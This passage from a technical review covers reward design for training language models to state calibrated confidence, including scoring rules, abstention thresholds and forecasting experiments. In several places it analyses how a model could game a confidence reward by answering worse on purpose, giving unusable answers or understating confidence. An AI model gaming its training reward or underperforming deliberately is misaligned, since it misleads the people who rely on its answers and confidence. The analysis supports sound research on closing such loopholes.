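The trained models mostly followed this order. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident when trained on correctness only and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, while RLCR and the hybrid left it well calibrated. The other datasets and models showed similar trends, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where it often gave answers in an invalid format. Tan and colleagues attribute the exception to these answers, which lowered the model's accuracy and so distorted its measured calibration.

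The experiment doesn't separate the direction of a penalty from its strength. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a report of 70% about a seventh as much as RLCR does, so it does little to correct a model that starts out overconfident. A fairer test would give every reward the same average penalty and vary only the direction.

Rewards at the underconfident end may also reduce accuracy. The hybrid can't be gamed, but on hard DeepMath-103K questions it was nearly 13 points less accurate than training on correctness only. This may be because it adds little reward for improving an answer that is unlikely to be right. At a stated confidence of 30%, a right answer gets 0.36 more than a wrong one under the hybrid, compared with 0.46 under Underconfidence-4, 0.60 under RLCR and 1 under correctness only. The hybrid and Underconfidence-4 had the two lowest accuracies of all the ungameable rewards on DeepMath-103K,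 at every level of difficulty.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

A developer can also close the loophole by not using the confidence reward to train the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) first have the model answer, and they then treat that answer as fixed. The model states a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and training adjusts only this step. The reward is the log score of the confidence, clipped near 0 and 1. Because training doesn't reinforce the choice of answer, the model gains nothing by giving a worse one.

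After Llama-3-8B was trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The confidence and the answers come from the same parameters, so training one could have affected the other, but accuracy changed by less than two points in four other models. Calibration also improved on medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not on everyday knowledge questions, where it went from 0.28 to 0.29.

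This method aims only to preserve accuracy, so a developer who also wants better answers has to train for them separately. Damani and colleagues took the HotpotQA model already trained on correctness and used the Brier score to reward only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall, but barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on correctness is a poor starting point.

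*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains accuracy and confidence at the same time but with separate signals. It proves that a joint reward produces conflicting updates when a model is overconfident and its more confident attempts are also more often right: reinforcing right answers makes high confidence more common, while better calibration requires it to become less common. The conflict affects the path of training but not its goal, since under RLCR the best answer with an honest confidence still receives the highest reward.

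The DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the stated confidence. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B, which wrote its confidence as text, over five sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
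| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for separating the signals. The comparison with RLCR is less clear, because DCPO's accuracy was 8.8 points higher than RLCR's on the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 questions, but the two methods tied on the much larger MATH-500. RLCR gives little reward for right answers at low confidence, which may explain some of the difference on hard problems. On one set of programming problems, DCPO solved 31.4%, RLCR solved 26.7%, and a model trained only on correctness solved 32.0%.

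DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines the attempt's own correctness with the share of the group's attempts that were right. Suppose the two parts count equally, 70% of the attempts are right, and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. Reporting 85% gives an expected penalty of 0.15, while the honest 70% gives 0.21. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to the right confidence, but they assume a strictly proper rule. Squaring the difference would make 70% the best report in this example and require no other change to the method.

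### When the log score is safe

The log score gives the model no reason to answer badly if the answer is fixed before the confidence step, or if the confidence reward isn't used to train the answer. Clipping is still useful in these cases to avoid infinite penalties.

If one reward trains both the answer and the confidence, the log score needs to be both clipped and scaled down. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, confidences stayed between 1/202 and 201/202, yet the full log score still ruined accuracy on DeepMath-103K. If a correct answer earns one point and confidences are clipped to between ε and 1 − ε, the log term's multiplier can be at most 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 0.22 for ε = 1%, 0.14 for 0.1% and 0.11 for 0.01%. A developer who wants the model to distinguish smaller probabilities therefore has to give the log term less weight.

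Scaling down the log score also weakens the incentive to report honest confidence near 50%. With a multiplier of 0.188, the log term penalizes a small error there a little over a third as much as RLCR's Brier term does. It penalizes small errors more than the Brier term only below about 10% and above about 90%. The scaled log score is therefore a reasonable choice for users who need to tell a 95% answer from a 99% one. RLCR gives a stronger training signal when a model is right about half the time.

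## Experiments that fit the reward to the user's threshold

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence, which users can compare with their own decision thresholds. A developer can instead tell the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this for tests of language models. They argue that models guess partly because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Under their proposal, each question states a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

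p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Ordinary test scoring has a threshold of zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

Like any rule based on a single threshold, this one is not strictly proper. At a threshold of 75%, the model's choice to answer or say "I don't know" shows only whether its confidence is above or below 75%.

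### Telling existing models the threshold

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tried this on four leading models of the time, using 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. Stating a threshold of 50% also raised their scores under that threshold's penalty, for example from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. But at 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better never answering.

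In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found an even weaker response to stated penalties. They told 11 models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and tested them on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. A penalty of 100 points corresponds to a threshold of 99%. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and models may detect a gap in their knowledge more easily than an error in their reasoning, which could explain the difference.

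A model can also have a threshold that nobody stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from its internal outputs and found that it abstained about half the time when that confidence was 77%. Users with other thresholds would want it to answer more or less often.

### Averaging over all thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (first published in December 2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to follow the stated threshold. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct mathematics problems, each with a random threshold between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and used Kalai and colleagues' scoring as the reward. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused some questions even at a threshold of zero, where refusing can never help.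 Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from sampling so many thresholds.

They then removed the threshold from the prompt. The model gave an answer and a confidence c, and its reward was the average of what users with different thresholds t would get if each accepted the answer only when c was at least t. To keep the rewards bounded, they rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies all three original rewards by 2(1 − t) and then adds 2t − 1 to each.

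Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Users with thresholds up to c accept the answer, and the rest get the reward for abstaining. If the answer is right, the average is

c + ∫ᶜ¹ (2t − 1) dt = c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²,

where the integral runs from c to 1. If the answer is wrong, the average is −c + (c − c²) = −c². These are the RLCR rewards, one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score.

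Wu and colleagues also tried a spread concentrated near 0 and 1, proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) between ε and 1 − ε. The same calculation gives a clipped log score. The table shows both rewards, where L = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

| Spread of thresholds | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Even, rescaled rewards | 2c − c² | −c² |
| Concentrated near 0 and 1, rescaled rewards | ln(c/ε)/L | ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε))/L |
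| Even, original rewards | c | c + ln(1 − c) |

Apart from a constant, the log version gives one point for a correct answer plus the log score multiplied by 1/L, the largest weight the log score can safely have. The averaging therefore sets the balance between correctness and confidence automatically. Tan and colleagues' proof that the two designs are equivalent implies the same.

The last row comes from *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a different team. *BAS* averages the original penalties without rescaling them, which produces the Brier–log hybrid. The result differs because the stakes are the same at every threshold only after rescaling. Under the original rewards, withholding a right answer always loses 1 point, while giving a wrong answer loses 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 99 points at a threshold of 99%, so strict users count for more in the average.

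### Brier against log on competition mathematics

Wu and colleagues compared the first two rewards on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. They measured calibration with a smoothed ECE, which doesn't sort reports into bins. They also calculated the ratio of right to wrong answers that users would accept across all thresholds, and divided that by the ratio of right to wrong answers when the model answers everything. The table converts this last measure from the logarithms they report.

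| Test | Reward | AUC | Smoothed ECE | Rise in right-to-wrong ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Correctness only | 0.877 | 0.223 | 1.2 times | 70.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Brier | 0.955 | 0.032 | 3.2 times | 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Clipped log | 0.894 | 0.075 | 3.7 times | 70.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Correctness only | 0.886 | 0.301 | 1.2 times | 60.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Brier | 0.951 | 0.077 | 3.0 times | 62.1% |
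| AIME 2025 | Clipped log | 0.900 | 0.084 | 3.9 times | 63.8% |

Both rewards gave better results than training for correctness alone. The Brier version had better discrimination and calibration in both years, while the log version raised the ratio of right to wrong answers more. Wu and colleagues take this larger rise to mean that the log version prevents false answers most aggressively when users are strict.

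But the ratio is a poor guide to honesty, because a model can raise it by understating its confidence. With thresholds spread evenly, the share of users who accept an answer equals its stated confidence, so the ratio rises by a factor equal to the average confidence in right answers divided by the average confidence in wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. If it reports these numbers honestly, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.8. If it reports 0% instead of 20%, the factor is 7.4, but users with thresholds below 20% lose answers they wanted.

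The two models differ in training algorithm as well as scoring rule. Wu and colleagues trained the log version with GRPO, which they found more stable for that reward, and the Brier version with PPO. Standard GRPO tends to push stated probabilities toward 0 and 1, which could raise the ratio and worsen calibration under any rule.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the models trained on the Brier and clipped log rewards had almost the same calibration error (0.177 and 0.174), but the log-trained model had a worse log loss (0.72 against 0.53). This is some evidence for the Brier reward as Wu and colleagues used it, but not for Brier over log in general.

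The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. The Brier version was trained only on mathematics, but its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.46, compared with 0.82 for the original model. It answered only 6% of those questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still far too confident.

### Making stated thresholds work

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced the earlier method's failure. It traced the failure largely to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which also makes models overconfident in forecasting.

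Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question in half of its attempts and abstains in the other half. The table shows the training signal for answering.

| Stated threshold | Divided, answer right | Divided, answer wrong | Not divided, answer right | Not divided, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −4.5 |

With the division, the signal is the same at both thresholds. Over many such questions, training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. Without the division, training favors answering only when that chance is above the stated threshold. Groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the threshold even after the division, but He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling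 the group size from 8 to 16 did not solve the problem.

Their method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), removes the division. Without it, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, which doesn't change whether answering has a positive expected reward. As b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, the penalty for a wrong answer at a threshold of 90% falls from 9 to 0.9, and the reward for a right one falls from 1 to 0.1. The weight function starts as the Brier–log hybrid's, which emphasizes strict users, and ends as Brier's, which weights all thresholds equally.

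He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions from mathematics and HotpotQA, with thresholds up to 90%, and tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the stated threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with the earlier method hardly changed.

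Restoring the division made the model ignore the threshold again, which is good evidence for their explanation. But removing the division was not enough by itself. With b fixed at 1 throughout, the model again barely distinguished the thresholds, and with b fixed at 0 its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

So the RLEC results refute the conclusion that one model can't learn to follow stated thresholds, at least for models of this kind. But accuracy can still fall below the threshold. The 81% accuracy is well short of 90%, and on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points. A model that overestimates what it knows will answer too often even if it understands the rule perfectly.

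### One confidence or a decision for each threshold

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, withholding RLCR's answer whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold t. The table shows results on all the test questions for two model sizes. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and abstaining 0. The scores are averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%.

| Model | Training | Accuracy if it always answers | Average shortfall below the threshold | Score |
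|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Correctness only | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30B | Correctness only | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

The smaller RLCR model's shortfall of 9.0 points probably reflects caution rather than overconfidence. When a model answers no questions at a threshold, He and colleagues count its accuracy there as zero. A model that met every threshold up to 80% and never reported 90% confidence would therefore have a shortfall of exactly 9.0. The smaller RLCR model also had the best score of the three at its size.

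At the larger size, RLEC won on both measures, even though the score, averaged over all thresholds, is half of RLCR's training reward. RLEC's lead came mainly from questions that depend on factual knowledge, while RLCR was slightly ahead on four of the five mathematics and science benchmarks. Each model had only one training run, so a second might change the ranking.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty on wrong answers. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 (a threshold of 91%) reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. With no penalty for errors, these models did as well as a model trained to state its confidence. They did better than that model when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. A single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted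 only weakly to it and did not perform as well as the separate models.

The specialist models do badly under penalties outside the range they were trained for. On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 points per question when errors carried no penalty, but −2.36 when each error carried a 20-point penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 20 refused every question.

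Models state confidence too coarsely for one honest number to serve all these users, as it should in principle. The RLCR model of He and colleagues used only multiples of 0.1, so it could not treat a user who needs 91% confidence differently from one who needs 99%. RLEC responded to differences of one percentage point in the stated threshold, even up to 95%, which was beyond its training range. Withholding an answer also protects people who would ignore a warning that it is probably wrong.

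A stated confidence gives the user information that a decision to answer does not. Suppose a lawyer asks for a precedent with a threshold of 60%, then decides to cite it in court, where they would want to be 95% sure. If the AI said 85%, the lawyer already knows to check the source. If it only answered, the lawyer has to ask again with the new threshold, and the AI may give a different answer. Users also rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

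A general-purpose assistant should state its confidence by default. If that confidence is honest, a developer can still use it to withhold doubtful answers from users who want that. The case for directly training the decision whether to answer is stronger when a service has one strict threshold that seldom changes, because Mohamadi and colleagues' specialists gained the most in that setting.

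## Experiments that train models to forecast real events

When an AI forecasts whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March, it outputs only a probability, so it can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer. It also can't influence the event. Developers can therefore use a proper scoring rule as the entire reward, without a bonus for correctness, and compare different rules directly.

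### Five rules on the same questions

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues published the closest test so far of how the choice of rule affects this kind of training. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times from the same starting point, changing only the reward. Three runs used the log, Brier and spherical scores, one each. The other two used rules from the beta family: Beta(2,8), whose weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, and Beta(8,8), which puts most of its weight near 50%.

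The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The researchers followed the method in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), in which the model gets only news from before a cutoff date, and later news shows whether the event happened. One question, with a cutoff of January 15, 2026, asked whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1. There were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, and about 28% of the events happened. In training, the model wrote eight forecasts for each question. Each run covered 6,400 questions, slightly less than one pass through the training set.

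Each model then forecast every test question five times. The table gives the results over all these forecasts.

| Training reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
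| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Always reporting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model improved on that by 0.018, and the models trained with the log and Brier rewards improved on it by almost 0.04. Training with each of the five rewards gave a better Brier score than no training, although only narrowly for Beta(8,8), where the 95% interval for the improvement is 0.001 to 0.026.

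Training on a scoring rule did not reliably give the best result under that rule. When the researchers scored all the models with the spherical score, the Brier-trained model came first and the spherical-trained model came third. Under Beta(2,8), the log-trained model came first and the model trained on Beta(2,8) came third. The model trained on Beta(8,8) was the worst of the five even under Beta(8,8).

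The weight function may explain part of this failure. Most of the events in these questions did not happen, but Beta(8,8) puts only 0.4% of its weight on thresholds below 20%, so it barely distinguishes a report of 2% from one of 15%. The model trained on Beta(8,8) scored worse than the untrained model under Beta(2,8), which emphasizes low thresholds. It also wrote over seven times as much per forecast as the spherical-trained model, so longer reasoning did not make up for the weak reward. With only one run, we can't tell whether the rule caused the extra length.

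The other four models are too close to rank. If we score one forecast per question instead of five, the model trained on Beta(2,8) comes first on both the Brier and log scores. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The next table shows the averages, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Measure | Trained on log | Trained on Brier |
|---|---|---|
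| Brier score | 0.1651 (0.1638 to 0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635 to 0.1682) |
| Log score | −0.513 (−0.518 to −0.510) | −0.524 (−0.527 to −0.520) |
| ECE | 0.043 (0.031 to 0.063) | 0.066 (0.059 to 0.073) |
| AUC | 0.740 (0.735 to 0.743) | 0.740 (0.733 to 0.752) |

The log reward had a slightly better average Brier score this time, but the difference is much smaller than the differences between runs with the same reward. The spherical and Beta(2,8) results in the main experiment also fall within the range of these six runs, but the Beta(8,8) result does not.

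On the log score, all three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones. If the reward made no difference, all three models in one group would still beat all three in the other by chance one time in ten. The log-trained models were also better calibrated on average, although the worst of them had a higher ECE than the best Brier-trained model. This is modest evidence that the log reward gives better calibration on questions like these.

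### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score but make different kinds of errors. Two of the researchers on the five-rule experiment, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had already developed a way to separate these errors, which they published with other colleagues in 2021. Bias means that the reports are too high or too low on average. Information is variation in the reports that follows the outcomes, such as higher reports for events that go on to happen. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes, as when a model is given the same news twice and reports 20% the first time and 40% the second.

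The method assumes that each event happens if a hidden, normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold. The forecaster sees an imperfect signal of this quantity. Bias is a shift of the signal up or down, information is how closely the signal follows the hidden quantity, and noise is variation in the signal that is unrelated to that quantity. The researchers estimate all three from the reports and outcomes, then calculate how much each one contributed to a change in the expected Brier score.

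The next table shows how much each contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the trained model got worse in that respect. The totals are one or two points below the observed improvements because they depend on the assumed model.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
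| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

Lower bias contributed the most under every rule. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suits a set of questions where about 72% of the events do not happen. Some of what they learned may therefore reflect how the researchers wrote the questions. A model that has learned to give low probabilities could do worse on questions where most of the events happen.

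The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement in different ways. The log-trained model was less noisy, while the Brier-trained model used more information. The three-seed repeat showed the same contrast, with an estimated probability above 99.9% under the statistical model. That figure depends on the assumption about hidden quantities and on three runs per rule, so it probably overstates the certainty. The equal AUCs in the repeat are consistent with this finding, because noise in individual reports can cancel out the benefit of extra information.

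This difference could matter to a developer who can generate several forecasts per question, because combining them removes noise but can't add information. In the main experiment, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. The Brier-trained model then had a slightly better log score too (−0.503 against −0.505). A developer who uses a single forecast has more reason to prefer the log-trained model, which gives more consistent reports.

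### How far the results generalize

The experiment covers one base model, one set of questions and, for three of the five rules, one run. All the runs shared the same settings, such as the learning rate, which may suit some rules better than others. The spherical or beta rewards might do better with settings tuned for them.

The test provides very little evidence about rare events, where the rules differ most in theory. Distinguishing a 0.1% forecast from a 1% forecast with the log score takes about 1,070 questions whose true probability is 1%, and this test had only 965 questions in total. Clipping at 0.001 and 0.999 also removed any reward for distinguishing between probabilities below 0.001.

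Ye and colleagues tested the division by the spread with both the Brier and log rewards, and their results favor Brier. Without the division, the Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one on the Brier score (0.673 against 0.687 on the scale from 0 to 2) and even on the log score (−1.515 against −1.542). These scores are worse than those in the five-rule experiment because the questions often had more than two possible outcomes.

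Part of the gap comes from unusable answers. The log-trained model gave 13 and the Brier-trained model gave 3. Without them, the gap is about 0.010 on both measures. Each reward had only one run, and the log reward was the version that stops being proper near zero. This result and the three-seed repeat suggest that neither rule has a large, general advantage in ordinary forecasting.

Other decisions about training can matter more than the scoring rule. In Ye and colleagues' main experiment, which used the Brier reward, the model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, searching the news available on each date. Its Brier score was 0.626, compared with 0.668 when the model practiced on only one date per event. This improvement is three times the gap between the Brier and log rewards.

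### Is the Brier reward more stable?

The forecasting company Mantic prefers the Brier score to the log score as a reward because it found that training was more stable with Brier. It reported this in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes/no questions, with eight forecasts per question, and did not divide the rewards by their spread. It suggested that Brier may be more stable because the score stays between 0 and 1, which makes the estimated updates less variable.

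Under the log score, a few surprising events can dominate an update based on 64 questions, the number Mantic used. Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 2% on one attempt and 10% on another, and the event happens. The two rewards differ by 1.61 under the log score and 0.15 under Brier. If the probabilities are 45% and 55% instead, the rewards differ by 0.20 and 0.10. The difference is therefore 8 times as large for the surprising event under the log score, but only 1.5 times as large under Brier.

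Mantic published no figures for the comparison and did not say whether it clipped the log score. Turtel and colleagues trained the same base model with a clipped log reward, and it gave no unusable answers on the test. Mantic's experience is a good reason to closely monitor training that uses the log score, but it doesn't show that a clipped version would fail.

Mantic trained the model on the Brier score but judged it on the log score. The test questions came from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that rescales the log score so that a report of 50% scores 0 points and a correct report of 100% scores 100. Training raised the average from 38.6 to 45.8 points (about −0.43 to −0.38 in natural-log units), slightly above the best general-purpose models that Mantic tested. Evidently, a model can improve a lot on one proper rule while training on another. However, some of the gain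 might reflect hindsight, because the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran until December of that year.

A bounded reward was also useful in an earlier experiment. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. They note that removing the division by the spread makes training more sensitive to outliers, but that the Brier score's bounds reduce this danger.

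The best model after training, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices did much better, at 0.151.

### Text that the score does not cover

A proper scoring rule grades only the reported probability, so it does not penalize faults in the reasoning text that leads to it. In the Polymarket experiment, one version of the model sometimes switched between Chinese and English while reasoning or wrote ungrammatical fragments. The researchers therefore subtracted points for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations when they trained on a larger set of 110,000 questions, most of them generated automatically.

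Such penalties leave the best report unchanged because they don't depend on the stated probability. Ye and colleagues prove this for their format penalties, as long as the model can give its best forecast in the required format.

The penalty for giving no usable probability needs more care, because if it is too small, the model can gain by not forecasting, much as a model that chooses its own answers can gain by failing on purpose. Suppose an unusable answer is scored as −0.5 under the log score. An honest report of 50% has an expected score of −0.69, so the model would do better to give an unusable answer. The same is true whenever its honest probability is between about 20% and 80%.

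Developers avoid this by scoring an unusable answer no higher than the worst valid forecast. The Polymarket experiment gave unusable answers −1 under the Brier reward. The five-rule experiment gave them −1 under the Brier and beta rules, 0 under the spherical score and −8 under the log score, whose worst value after clipping was −6.9.

### Learning from a single outcome

Each real event happens only once, so even a good forecast can get a bad score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model says 70% on one attempt and 80% on another. The 80% report gets the better Brier score by 0.05 if the event happens, and the 70% report gets the better score by 0.15 if it doesn't. The accurate report is better by 0.01 on average, but on any one question like this, training has a 70% chance of rewarding the less accurate one.

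It would take about 340 such questions to show that 70% is the better report, using the rule of thumb of two standard errors. Other scoring rules would need a similar number, about 310 for the log score and about 360 for the spherical score.

This may also help explain why the five-rule experiment reduced bias more than it increased information. A general tendency to report probabilities that are too high affects thousands of questions, so training can detect it. Far fewer questions depend on how much weight to give a particular kind of evidence.

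Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that this noise spoiled training on NFL football games. Their model had to state the probability that the team with the ball would win, at any point in a game. Training with the Brier score against the final result made calibration worse, because each result pulled the model toward whatever had happened. Training also changed the reasoning that the model wrote before giving its number. A lucky report of 90% reinforced the argument that led to it, even if the argument was poor, and the model's arguments became incoherent.

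Singh and colleagues replaced the final result with an empirical win rate, which is how often teams had won from similar situations in past games. If that rate is r, the reward for a report p is −(p − r)². When the true probability is r, this gives the same training signal on average as scoring against single outcomes, because the two expected rewards differ only by r(1 − r), which does not depend on the report. Using the win rate also removes the noise from individual game results, so with a win rate of 70%, a report of 70% always scores 0.01 higher than a report of 80%.

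They also kept training from changing the model's reasoning. In one version the model gave its probability directly, and in another it reasoned in words but training changed only how it wrote the final number. With the new reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. It was better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model with no special training, although the two had the same Brier score.

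A simple table of past win rates also reached that Brier score, so the language model was no more accurate than the table. The market still scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live game information that the model lacked. A reward based on past rates can't teach a model to use information that those rates leave out. Such a reward also needs many similar cases, which exist for football games but not for most ceasefires or elections.

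The choice of scoring rule matters less when the target is a probability. Even the absolute error, |p − r|, would reward honesty, because it is smallest when the report equals the target.

Single outcomes did work as a reward in the news experiments, possibly because the questions covered thousands of different events. Every play in an NFL game shares the same final result, so the tens of thousands of plays in a season provide fewer than 300 independent outcomes, one per game.

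Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of noise with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Some runs rewarded a small model for being close to the correct answer. Others replaced that answer with a random outcome, so that a correct answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the model answered correctly about 75% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for using the correct format reached about 67%, so training on the random outcomes was no better than training with no information about the answers.

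In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that these runs used standard GRPO, which divides by the spread, before Levy knew that this harms calibration. The note says that this weakens the results for outcome-based training. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from noise alone.

Levy also trained small models on real events, using market prices as the target. On 512 popular Polymarket questions, their forecasts were closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. But only the small models had been trained to match those prices, so the test does not show that they predicted events better.

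*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and prices as training targets as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Outcomes are correct but noisy, while prices are steadier but can be wrong when few people trade or when traders copy each other. A model that learns to match prices also learns these errors.

### Questions without a list of answers

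Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that bad reasoning has a good chance of getting a yes/no question right by luck. To reduce this noise, they generated about 52,000 open-ended training questions from news articles, each with a short answer, usually a name or a place. Their model, OpenForecaster, gives one answer and states the probability q that it is right.

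The model now chooses an answer again, so the reward has to discourage deliberate errors. Chandak and colleagues start with the RLCR reward and add a second point for a correct answer:

2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right,

−q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right, an honest report earns an average of p² under RLCR and p + p² with the extra point. The same answer and stated probability maximize both rewards, but the extra point increases how much the model gains from finding a better answer to a hard question. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward under RLCR and 0.0575 with the extra point, almost eight times as much.

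Chandak and colleagues report that rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, while the RLCR reward alone made the model explore less on hard questions. Combining the two rewards made their 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger models of the time in both accuracy and calibration. A similar change might help RLCR on difficult mathematics.

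## How rankings change with the rule, and which rules benchmarks use

Two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Researchers check how often this happens by rescoring forecasts with known outcomes under another rule.

### Scoring old forecasts again

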